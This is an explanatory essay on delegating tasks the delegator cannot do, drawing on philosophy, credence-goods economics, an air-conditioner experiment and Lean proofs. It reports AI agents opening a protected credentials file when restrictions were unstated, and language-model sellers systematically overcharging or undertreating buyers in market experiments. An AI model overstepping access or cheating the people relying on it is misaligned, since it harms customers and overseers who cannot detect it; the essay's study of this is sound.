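# Can people reliably specify what they want from an AI doing a task they cannot do themselves?

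## What it takes to ask for something you cannot do

Delegation means handing a task to someone else while still caring how it turns out. People rely on surgeons, tax advisers and translators for work they could not do themselves, and they now delegate a growing share of such work to AI systems. The *delegator* is the person who hands over the task, and the *agent* is the person or AI system that performs it. The *specification* is everything the delegator conveys about what counts as a good result, whether through instructions, examples, tests or rewards.

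People who delegate a task they could do themselves can usually fix a poor specification after seeing the first attempt, but people who could not do the task may leave out something important and never notice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in "deep research agents", AI systems that search the literature and write long reports with citations. Developers build these agents for questions that users cannot easily answer, yet train and test them as if users could word those questions perfectly.

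### Doing, stating, recognising, finding out

A tenant in Osaka who reads no Japanese might ask an AI system to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She can say that the letter should be accurate and friendly and should ask for a repair before winter, but that is only part of what would make it good. She cannot tell whether a draft strikes the right tone. If it doesn't, she may find out later when the landlord complains, or she may never find out because he just becomes slower to reply.

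Her case involves four separate abilities: performing a task, stating what a good result is, recognising a good result when shown one, and learning later that a result was bad. Computer scientists call the first *generation* and the third *verification*. How much easier verification is than generation, if at all, varies by field, and open mathematical problems provide the clearest examples.

Plato argued in the *Republic* that the person who uses a thing is a better judge of it than the person who makes it. The flute player tells the flute maker which flutes play well and what kind to make, and the maker obeys. The player has knowledge, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets by listening to the player. Similarly, the horseman understands what makes a good bit and good reins, but the smith and the leather-worker who make them do not. Aristotle used a similar argument to defend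 letting ordinary citizens call officials to account, against the objection that only a doctor can judge a doctor. He wrote that the master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. But he limited this claim to arts whose products people can recognise without possessing the art.

That restriction matters because people learn to recognize good work by seeing how earlier results turned out. The flute player is a good judge because the player has used many flutes and found their faults. A guest can taste that the sauce is good but not whether the chicken will make everyone ill by morning. The tenant in Osaka is not in the flute player's position, since her letter has to work on the landlord. In a note to his translation of the *Republic*, Paul Shorey quotes Coleridge for the opposite view,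 that those who do things for others generally know more about those things than the people they do them for, as a groom knows more about horses than his master. Which view fits a given case depends on how much of the work's quality the user experiences, and how soon.

People who can do a task also cannot always describe how they do it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Similarly, most people can recognise an acquaintance at a glance, but any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then used the picture only as one clue among several. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs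 of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated; he recognised the man only in a film of him walking.

Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without fully putting it into words, because a teacher who relies on the pupil's intelligence to carry out an instruction has not, to that extent, defined what the pupil must do. Pointing at an example leaves the same gap, since the learner still has to work out what about the example matters. If this is right, no specification is complete by itself, and the agent always supplies part of it. Experts and laypeople both leave things unsaid, but an expert will usually notice when a draft has gone wrong.

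### Meno's puzzle

The oldest form of this difficulty is in Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's 1924 translation). Socrates admits that he does not know what virtue is and proposes to inquire into it. Meno asks how he will look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he will recognise it if he finds it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which a man cannot inquire about what he knows, because he has no need to, or about what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about. The restatement omits Meno's question about recognising the answer, but a delegator can fail at that as well as at framing the question.

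The puzzle only holds if the person asking knows nothing, and people usually know at least what problem they want solved. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) built a theory of library search on this in *ASK for Information Retrieval*. The retrieval systems of their day looked for the document that best matched the user's request, which assumes that users can specify what is missing from their own knowledge. They thought this unrealistic, because people come to the system when they lack that knowledge. They proposed that users describe their problem instead, and that the system work out from the description what might resolve it. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had needs for which plain matching looked appropriate.

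Taylor (1967), in *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed specialist librarians about how they find out what a visitor wants when the visitor is describing something he does not know. He distinguished four stages of a need. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words, then becomes a rambling description in their mind, then a clear question, and finally the question they put to the library, cut down to what they think the files can provide. The librarian hears this last version and has to work back to the original need. One librarian recalled a man who asked about "contact terminals". It took several exchanges about plugs, jacks and solder to establish that he meant terminals with wire wrapped around them.

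The same pattern appears with newer technology. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which the researcher reworded a query after reading an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information absent from the first. In 45% of those, the researcher had left out the scope (a period, a place, a population), in 37% a technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer. The sample is small, and because it includes only reworded queries, the figures cannot show how often first requests fall short. Some of the omissions may have been due to haste. Still, these users could say more after seeing an answer than before, which partly answers Meno, because a wrong result can teach someone what to ask for if they can see that it is wrong.

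### What a request lets through

Let W be the set of results that the delegator would want, and R the set of results that satisfy the request. Results in both sets are fine, and a result in W but not in R is a lost opportunity. The problem is results in R but not in W, which meet the request but are not what the delegator wants. A request that allows such results is *underspecified*. For example, an accurate, friendly letter to the landlord, written in the plain verb forms that Japanese speakers use with friends and family, could meet all three of the tenant's requirements but still be one she would regret sending.

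Each requirement the delegator adds removes some results from R. Ideally, R ends up non-empty and entirely inside W, but in practice nobody achieves this by listing every requirement. People leave out what they expect any reader to infer, just as customers don't mention features they take for granted. *TestJack* (2026), a study of how to audit coding benchmarks, finds that people who write programming tasks for AI do this too. The omissions usually do no harm, because the agent needs to pick only one result from R, and an agent with enough background knowledge will pick one that is also in W.

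When the agent is missing information, the outcome depends on what kind is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote versions of each with something made vague or left out. They ran five AI models on these versions, each in four "harnesses" (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), and scored every run against the full original task, including any requirement they had withheld.

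| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal left out | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A delegator who forgets to state the goal will generally notice, since the agent usually returns no finished work. Forgotten restrictions are harder to notice. When they were left out, the agents finished as often as before, but every finished run had broken a rule, for instance by opening a protected file of credentials on the way to a correct result. This is partly due to the design, because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that invited violations and an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has mentioned. Still, the experiment cleanly measures results that lie in R and outside W, and someone who inspected only the finished product would have missed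 all the violations.

Small gaps also add up. Suppose a delegator leaves 20 requirements of a task unstated, and the agent meets each by default with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For a 95% chance of meeting them all, the agent would have to meet each one with probability of about 0.997.

The chance of meeting all 20 requirements depends heavily on whether failures are independent. With the same 0.95 for each requirement, it could be as high as 0.95 if failures always occur together, because the agent either grasps the situation or misses it completely. It could also be zero, if every result fails exactly one requirement. A delegator who cannot do the task could easily spot the bad results in the first case, since they fail all 20 requirements, but would find it harder in the second, where every result is good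 work with a single flaw.

Real requirements also vary in how easy they are to guess. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, including travel advice, and gave models prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather, the share was 22.9%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones very likely guess better, but they probably still fill in what most people usually want and do worst on what is peculiar to the case. An agent may also recognise an implied requirement and skip it. *TestJack* points out that training which rewards a model for passing tests gives it no credit for behaviour that the tests do not cover.

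Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by as much as 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt. Better models can handle longer lists, but people still can't list requirements they never thought of.

### Three ways of not knowing

The tenant may not know a fact, such as whether her lease obliges the landlord to pay for the boiler. There is then a definite answer to whether she would want a given letter, but she lacks the information to work it out and can ask for it.

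She may also not know her own preference. Perhaps she has never considered whether she would give up a quick repair to keep good relations with the landlord. No one can look up the answer for her, because W has no settled boundary yet. Taylor thought that a need at its earliest stage changes in form and criteria as information arrives. If so, a good questioner helps her form the preference as well as uncover it.

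She may also never have heard that Japanese verbs carry grades of politeness. This is *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure how likely it is. Schipper's survey of the formal literature, *Unawareness* (2014), describes it as a lack of conception rather than of information. His example is a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price but has never thought of a certain innovation. The potential buyer knows that the innovation might add $20 but has never thought of the lawsuit. Each can ask about the event they are uncertain about, but not about the one they have never thought of. People may well suspect that there are things they have not thought of, but they cannot know specifically what those things are.

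Unawareness differs in kind from uncertainty, as a short proof that Schipper credits to Dekel and colleagues shows. The standard model of knowledge in economics lists all possible states of the world and describes what a person knows by the states she can rule out. In this model, people know whatever is true in every state. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event E, so the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state, and she therefore knows it. But if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of her own unawareness of it. Being unaware of something includes not knowing that one does not know it, so she cannot know that statement. This contradiction means that nobody in the model is ever unaware of anything. To represent unawareness, theorists have had to build richer models in which different people work with different lists of possibilities.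 A procedure that asks a delegator to rank or weigh the items on a fixed list likewise makes no allowance for possibilities she is unaware of.

How hard unawareness is to fix depends on its source. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes between failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts to conceive of it, and being unable to process it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory pays no attention to the dog that did nothing in the night, but he understands as soon as Holmes mentions it, so a delegator like him needs only a reminder. The tenant needs a short lesson in Japanese grammar to understand a question about verb forms. A client with a long contract may know every word in it but be unable to work out what it commits her to, and neither a reminder nor a lesson would be enough to help her.

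People who have thought about delegation to AI disagree about how much the delegator needs to know. Some think the delegator's ignorance is the main obstacle, because people who do not know a field leave out the requirements that matter most and cannot tell from the result that anything is missing. Some apply this even to experts, and expect the client's ignorance to be the bottleneck when AI does alignment research. Others think the delegator can know rather little, because checking results, answering an agent's questions and asking indirectly for "whatever I would want if I understood this" can recover what the first request left out.

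Neither view is likely to hold for every task, so it makes sense to consider tasks one at a time. For each task the delegator cannot do, we can ask whether they can say what they want, whether they can recognise it when they see it, and whether they would find out in time if they got something else.

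## Repairs, taxi rides and air conditioners: buying from people who know more

A driver whose car has started to make a strange noise can say that she wants a car that runs and a small bill, and she can hear afterwards whether the noise has gone. But she does not know which repair the car needs, and if it runs again she cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced parts unnecessarily. The mechanic does know, and he earns more from some repairs than from others.

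Economists call a good or service a *credence good* if its buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts credence goods with ordinary goods like petrol, which buyers know in advance, search goods like clothes, which they can inspect in the shop, and experience goods like wine, which they can judge once they have drunk it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods to the list in 1973 and gave repairs as a typical example. Medicine is another. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this if surgeons sold more operations to people who could not judge whether they needed them,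 but it does not prove fraud, because doctors may simply be warier of surgery.

### The minor fault and the major one

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expert can tell whether the customer's problem is minor or major, but the customer cannot. This makes three frauds possible. *Undertreatment* is a minor repair for a major problem, which leaves it unfixed. *Overtreatment* is a major repair for a minor problem, which works but wastes money. *Overcharging* is doing a minor repair and billing for a major one.

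Suppose a working car is worth 10 to the driver, and the two faults are equally likely. A minor repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only the minor fault, while a major repair costs it 6 and fixes either. The garage advertises the minor repair at 4 and the major one at 8, and the driver has to accept its diagnosis once she has handed over the car.

If nothing constrains the garage, it earns most by always doing the minor repair and charging for the major one, for a profit of 8 − 2 = 6. It never overtreats, because it can charge for a major repair without doing one. Half the time the fault is minor, and the driver gains 10 − 8 = 2. The other half of the time she pays 8 for a car that still does not run. Her average result is −3, so if she understands the garage's incentives she will stay away.

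Now suppose the garage is liable for failure and has to fix the car, so it can no longer undertreat. It still charges 8 for every minor repair, but the driver always gets a working car and gains 2, which makes her better off than before.

Suppose instead that the garage is not liable but the driver can verify which repair it did, for example by asking for the old parts. The garage can no longer overcharge, and its choice of repair depends on its profit on each. At prices of 4 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one, it makes 2 on either and has no reason to lie. At 3 and 9 it makes 1 on the minor repair and 3 on the major one, so it overtreats. At 6 and 8 it makes 4 and 2, so it undertreats.

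| What protects the driver | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Profitable | Pointless | Profitable |
| Liability for failure | Impossible | Pointless | Profitable |
| Verifiable repairs | Profitable if the minor repair has the larger margin | Profitable if the major repair has the larger margin | Impossible |
| Both | Impossible | Profitable if the major repair has the larger margin | Impossible |

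Competition should also push prices down. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, calculate that with four sellers, four buyers and these costs, selfish sellers and well-informed buyers would gain a combined 12 with no protection and 24 with either liability or verifiability. Under verifiability, competing sellers would settle on equal margins for the two repairs, because a buyer who can work out the margins will avoid any seller who profits more from one repair than the other.

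This result is encouraging for people who delegate what they cannot do, because neither protection requires the driver to understand engines. Liability requires her to notice that the car still doesn't run and to be able to prove it. For verifiability, she has to see what the mechanic did, though not whether it was necessary. But the result also depends on Dulleck and Kerschbamer's assumptions that customers are alike and that having one expert diagnose the fault and another repair it would be too costly. The equal margins are also hard to arrange. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, call them appealing in theory but impossible to put into practice across all medical treatments.

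### What sellers do when the customer cannot tell

Economists have tested these predictions by sending people who knew the right answer to pose as customers who did not. Taxi rides suit this method because the passenger nearly always arrives and detours are easy to measure. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) sent three men to the same taxi stand in Athens a minute or two apart, all going to the same place. The first named the destination in Greek and said nothing more. The second also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver could assume that a Greek from out of town knew the tariff but not the streets, and that a foreigner knew neither. Each passenger carried a hidden GPS logger that recorded the route.

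The full experiment covered 348 rides on 16 routes (Balafoutas 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, while both kinds of stranger got detours about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the foreigners for the distance driven, compared with about 5% of the Greek speakers. The published paper, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), found no effect of how rich the passenger looked. Most drivers were honest, but those who cheated tended to choose the fraud their passenger was least able to detect.

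In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, one test patient took the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had a patch of decay confined to the enamel, which should not be drilled according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended fillings or other invasive treatment anyway, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. They proposed between one and six fillings, and their estimates together named 13 different teeth.

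Greed alone does not easily explain why the dentists picked 13 different teeth, since a dentist who only wanted to sell a filling could have pointed to the one visible spot. Some may have misread the X-ray. But money probably also played a part, because dentists with shorter waiting times, and so more free time, were more likely to make a needless recommendation. Each extra day of waiting time went with a drop of more than one percentage point in that likelihood. This is only a correlation, and worse dentists may also have fewer patients. The cause makes little difference to the patient, who gets an unnecessary filling whether the dentist misread the X-ray or wanted the money.

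Sellers also cheat more when someone other than the customer is paying. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, took computers to repair shops and told some shops that an insurer would cover the bill. The average price was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it, mostly because shops replaced parts needlessly and charged for too many hours. In a later survey of 15 shops, most chose the explanation that insured customers care less about keeping costs down. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, found that taxi drivers were about 13% more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay.

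A customer might try to protect herself by learning a little about the problem first. Balafoutas recommends at least appearing to know something, such as by using a few technical terms at the garage. The evidence for this is mixed. When the dental patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to an online diagnosis service, the rate of needless recommendations did not change significantly. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter sent customers to computer shops with their own diagnosis. In an early version of the study, a correct diagnosis did not lower the price, and a wrong one more than doubled it. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) found that telling the shop about a second opinion neither raised the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price.

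The costly wrong diagnosis shows that a longer specification can be worse than a shorter one. A customer who says "it won't start" leaves the shop to find the fault. If she wrongly says the hard disk has failed, she rules out the cheap repair she would have wanted, and the shop can charge her for what she asked for.

### When the seller is a language model

An AI system that gives tax advice or diagnoses a rash also sells a credence good. Experiments have begun to test whether such systems exploit the people who rely on them. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran the market described above for a single round, with the same costs and real money. In one version, the sellers and buyers were American adults recruited online. In another, human buyers faced sellers run by Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to maximise its owner's earnings.

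Only 15 to 20% of the human sellers overcharged, although they would have earned more that way. The language model did the minor repair and charged for the major one every time the rules allowed it. Buyers seem to have expected a difference like this. With no protection, 66% of them went to a human seller, but only 44 to 50% went to the AI, depending on the market data it was given. When sellers were liable for failure, the share was 77 or 78% for both. Without liability, groups of four buyers earned at most 5.17 in total from AI sellers, and in some conditions lost money, whereas they would have earned 6.4 by staying out of the market.

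The model was following its instructions, and it behaved differently when given others. Erlei then let human sellers delegate their decisions to the model and choose its objective. When buyers could not see the objective and had no protection, 53% of them picked a seller whose model had a selfish objective. When they could see it, this fell to 11%, and the share who picked a model told to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller rose from 20% to 58%. The market then achieved 74% of the maximum possible gain, up from 52%. Buyers cannot inspect a mechanic's motives this way, but they could in principle read the instructions a company gives its AI. However, Erlei's buyers could trust that the displayed objective was the real one, and buyers outside the experiment might not be able to.

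More recently, Erlei and Meub had the language model GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. With no stated objective, no buyer protection and no way for buyers to recognise a previous seller, the seller agents planned to undertreat 99.8% of major problems, compared with 73% among human sellers in an earlier laboratory experiment. When told to care only about fairness, they planned to undertreat 1.7%. The buyer agents did little to discourage cheating, because they bought when prices were low and ignored the margins that would have revealed which repair the seller preferred. As a result, making repairs verifiable cut the market's efficiency from 47% to 9% when agents had no stated objective, whereas it raised the human market's efficiency from 13% to 34%. Someone who sends an AI agent to deal with a better-informed seller can therefore still be exposed to cheating.

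These experiments probably overstate how often a deployed assistant would cheat a customer. The models played an abstract game between "Player A" and "Player B", under instructions to find a strategy, and the rules permitted everything they did. Both models have also been superseded. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) used a more realistic setting, in which seven leading models advised people on twelve investments, some of them fraudulent. Across 3,360 conversations, the models warned about fraud more consistently than 1,201 laypeople in the same role, even when the investor was keen to buy. But those models had nothing to sell. How honest an AI expert is may depend largely on whose interests it is instructed to put first, which most customers cannot see.

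### The second hose

In all these cases, somebody knew that the customer was getting a bad deal. A product can also have a flaw that few buyers notice, and then no seller needs to lie. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought he had found an example in cheap portable air conditioners, and a long argument followed on the forum LessWrong.

A portable air conditioner blows hot air out of the window through a hose. If it has only one hose, that air comes from the room, so an equal amount of warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth thought one-hose units were so inefficient that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood the problem, and that the market had not fixed it because they didn't understand it. In *Preregistration* (April 2022), writing as johnswentworth, he announced that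 he would test his own unit with and without a cardboard second hose. He predicted that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50%, and most likely double it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected a smaller effect. He reasoned that each unit of exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to the gap between exhaust and indoor temperature, while the outdoor air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature. The fraction of cooling lost is therefore

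(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor).

For example, if it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 120°F, the loss is (90 − 80)/(120 − 80), or 25%. Christiano estimated a typical loss of 25 to 30%. If one hose delivers 70 to 75% of the cooling of two, then two hoses deliver between 1/0.75 and 1/0.70 times as much cooling as one, which is the 33 to 43% improvement he predicted.

Both predictions were too high. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that using two hoses instead of one increased the temperature difference from 20.6°F to 22.7°F on low fan (10%) and from 18.7°F to 22.2°F on high fan (19%).

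Wentworth had also measured the room with the unit switched off, and it was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. Neighbouring rooms were probably keeping it cool, or it was warming up very slowly. Either way, much of the temperature difference he had chosen to measure was not due to the air conditioner. He then compared the indoor temperature in each high-fan test with the temperature when the unit was off, an analysis he had not preregistered. By this measure, the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about twice as much. Christiano's formula gave a similar answer once Wentworth put in the measured temperatures, because the exhaust was much cooler than Christiano had guessed.

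The reanalysis is reasonable but fragile, because it relies on a single control run, which Wentworth did in the evening, when it was cooler outside. If we instead subtract the control's 13.1°F from the other indoor-outdoor differences, two hoses cool about 1.6 times as much as one on high fan and 1.3 times as much on low. The second hose clearly helped and, given the physics, probably helped a lot, but these measurements alone don't show that it doubled the cooling.

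Critics objected that Wentworth had kept his conclusion after his main prediction failed. One, who had worked as an engineer on consumer products, pointed out that the one-hose unit had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than most people want, and saw no reason to make it more expensive. The engineer added that shipping boxes, price points and the way shoppers filter their searches all limit what a company can sell, and that anyone who wants a two-hose unit can already buy one. Another commenter suggested that Wentworth was himself the misled consumer, likely to overpay next time for cooling he did not need.

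Wentworth replied that a hose costs about $20 on a product that sells for $300 to $500, which is cheap for anything close to twice the cooling. The claim that the unit did its job is also weaker than it sounds, since by his figures the room was already at about 69°F with the unit off. A hotter room would have been a better test, but even that could not have settled the main disagreement, which was about whether people choose one hose out of ignorance. To find out, someone would have to explain the difference to a group of shoppers and see whether they then bought something else.

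Wentworth had used the temperature difference as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what he cared about. He concluded that the metric people choose will almost always fail to measure what they intended, especially on their first try. He had described his test in detail, invited criticism and taken predictions from someone who disagreed with him, and the metric was still wrong. He could see this only because he had included a control. He also admitted that people avoid unwelcome conclusions by throwing out preregistered analyses, and said he would keep count of how often he did so.

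In a later exchange, Wentworth accepted that it is usually easy to buy something whose important properties are easy to check. But he worried that some of the important properties are usually hard to check. The owner of a refrigerator soon knows whether it keeps milk cold, but may never find out that better insulation would have halved the electricity bill. Wentworth's own example was a desk that makes his neck sore hours later, when it takes some effort to trace the soreness to the desk.

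He applied the same reasoning to AI when, while waiting to run the test, he considered making AI companies liable for the harm their systems do, such as a disaster caused by a bug in AI-written code. He thought this would help a great deal if people generally notice problems, but that otherwise companies would mostly end up with AI systems whose bad behaviour is too subtle for anyone to sue over. The credence goods model has the same limit, since a garage's liability protects a driver only if she can tell her car is still broken.

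### Choosing whom to trust

Paul Graham, an essayist and startup investor, doubted that customers who can't judge the work can solve the problem by judging the worker instead. He wrote that a company can't make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because people without taste can't tell which designers are great. He called this the design paradox, and thought that people who can't program have the same difficulty when they hire programmers.

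The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he considered a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties such as licensing bodies rate their competence, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

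A novice often cannot follow the experts' arguments. Goldman thought the novice could still learn something by watching two experts debate, for instance if one answers every objection and the other does not. But this may only show who is better at debating. Experiments with competing advisers have since tested how much watching a debate helps.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they form their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose a second expert endorses a claim H. The endorsement supports H to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

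P(second expert endorses H | H is true) / P(second expert endorses H | H is false).

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the ratio is exactly 1 once we know the first opinion, and adding more experts who do the same gives us no new information. Several copies of the same language model may come close to this, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Independent opinions can help even a patient who knows no dentistry. If each dentist has a 28% chance of recommending a needless filling, the majority of three independent dentists will be wrong about 19% of the time, and the majority of five about 14%, which is a modest improvement for so many appointments. But the Swiss dentists who were wrong also disagreed about which teeth to fill, so a patient who compared two written plans would often have seen that at least one was mistaken. This is consistent with Bindra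 and colleagues' result, because they tested whether a second opinion changes what the seller does, not whether it helps the patient decide whom to hire.

A novice can also look for conflicts of interest without knowing anything about the subject. She can ask whether the person who diagnoses the problem also sells the remedy, as a garage does. A doctor who cannot sell drugs does not have this conflict. This check won't reveal honest incompetence, and she may have to hire someone with a conflict of interest if nobody else offers the service.

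Track records are the best answer to Graham, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction she could never have made. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy cannot judge the calculation behind an eclipse forecast, but she can look up at the stated time and see whether the sky goes dark. An astronomer who is repeatedly right earns her trust on questions she cannot check. Online reviews work similarly. Kerschbamer and colleagues found that reviews predicted computer repair prices well, whereas customers' own diagnoses did not help. But reviewers can report only what they noticed, such as what they paid and whether the computer works. Most don't know whether it needed the new part.

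## Open mathematical problems: an exact request for work one cannot do

Mathematics offers the strongest case that people can specify work they could not do themselves. Anyone who can state a conjecture precisely can also state what would settle it, either a proof or a disproof. A computer can then check either one step by step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

### Writing a conjecture for a computer

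Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. With definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, it looks like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces a whole number n and assumes that it is even and greater than 2. The second line states the conclusion, that n is the sum of two primes, p and q. The third line, `sorry`, is a placeholder for the missing proof. Someone who wants a proof can send these three lines to an AI system and ask it to replace the last one.

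Lean treats the statement as a *type*, in the programming sense, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to work out the type of the proposed proof and compares it with the statement. If the two match, the proof is valid, whether a mathematician wrote it or an AI system found it after many failed attempts.

A proof could still assume what it should prove, or prove a slightly different theorem. The submission platform for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, guards against both by building each theorem from its own stored copy of the statement and allowing only three standard axioms.

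Working in Lean can also reveal mistakes that people have missed. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the researchers had Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, write a formal version of a proof drafted by ChatGPT. They noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's draft had a gap: a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs did not. This confused them, because the formal proof was already complete. When they translated it back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

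But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, and someone has to translate the problem into that statement first. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of the Lean problem sets that developers use to test AI, finds that most defects arise in this translation. If the translator in the example above forgot the condition that n is greater than 2, the statement would be false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is even but is not the sum of two primes. An AI system could refute it in a line or two, and the kernel would accept the refutation, but it would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

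### A borrowed request

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one that was about 60 years old, as Scientific American reported in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

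The problem, number 1196, is about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. The example scores about 0.91, and the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. The highest possible score is lower for sets that contain only large numbers, and Erdős conjectured that it approaches 1 as the smallest allowed number grows.

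Price did not know this history. He said that he "didn't know what the problem was" and was just giving Erdős problems to the AI to see what it came up with. He also says he cannot verify the solutions he gets, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). He sent this one to his friend Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who saw that it might be important and alerted experts, including Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had once got stuck on the same problem. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. But it contained a new idea, the use of a formula familiar from neighbouring fields that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Lichtman and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, shortened the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes an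 AI system for formalizing research papers, later reported a complete Lean version of 3,988 lines.

Price could not have solved the problem or told whether the answer was right. He could still say exactly what he wanted, because Erdős had already written the question and Bloom, who maintained the list, had worked out the most sensible version wherever Erdős was unclear. The tenant in Osaka, by contrast, has no expert's version of her request to copy. Price and Barreto added skill at prompting. They had found that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts as if the problem were easier than it was. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check. These techniques can make a good answer more likely, but they don't define what a good answer is.

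### Is checking easier than doing?

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, generalises this contrast. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is roughly such a problem, with the proof as the certificate. The class *P* contains those problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a certificate. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

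Many people conclude from complexity theory that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, relies on this claim to argue that AI can do alignment research. John Wentworth, who tested the air conditioner, thinks the conclusion does not follow. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory shows at most that checking is easier than solving *when checking is easy*. Many of the things people want may lie outside NP.

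His example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a single word. But no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. To see why, suppose that a checker H could. We could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D halts and stops if H predicts that it does not. H is wrong about D either way, so no such checker exists.

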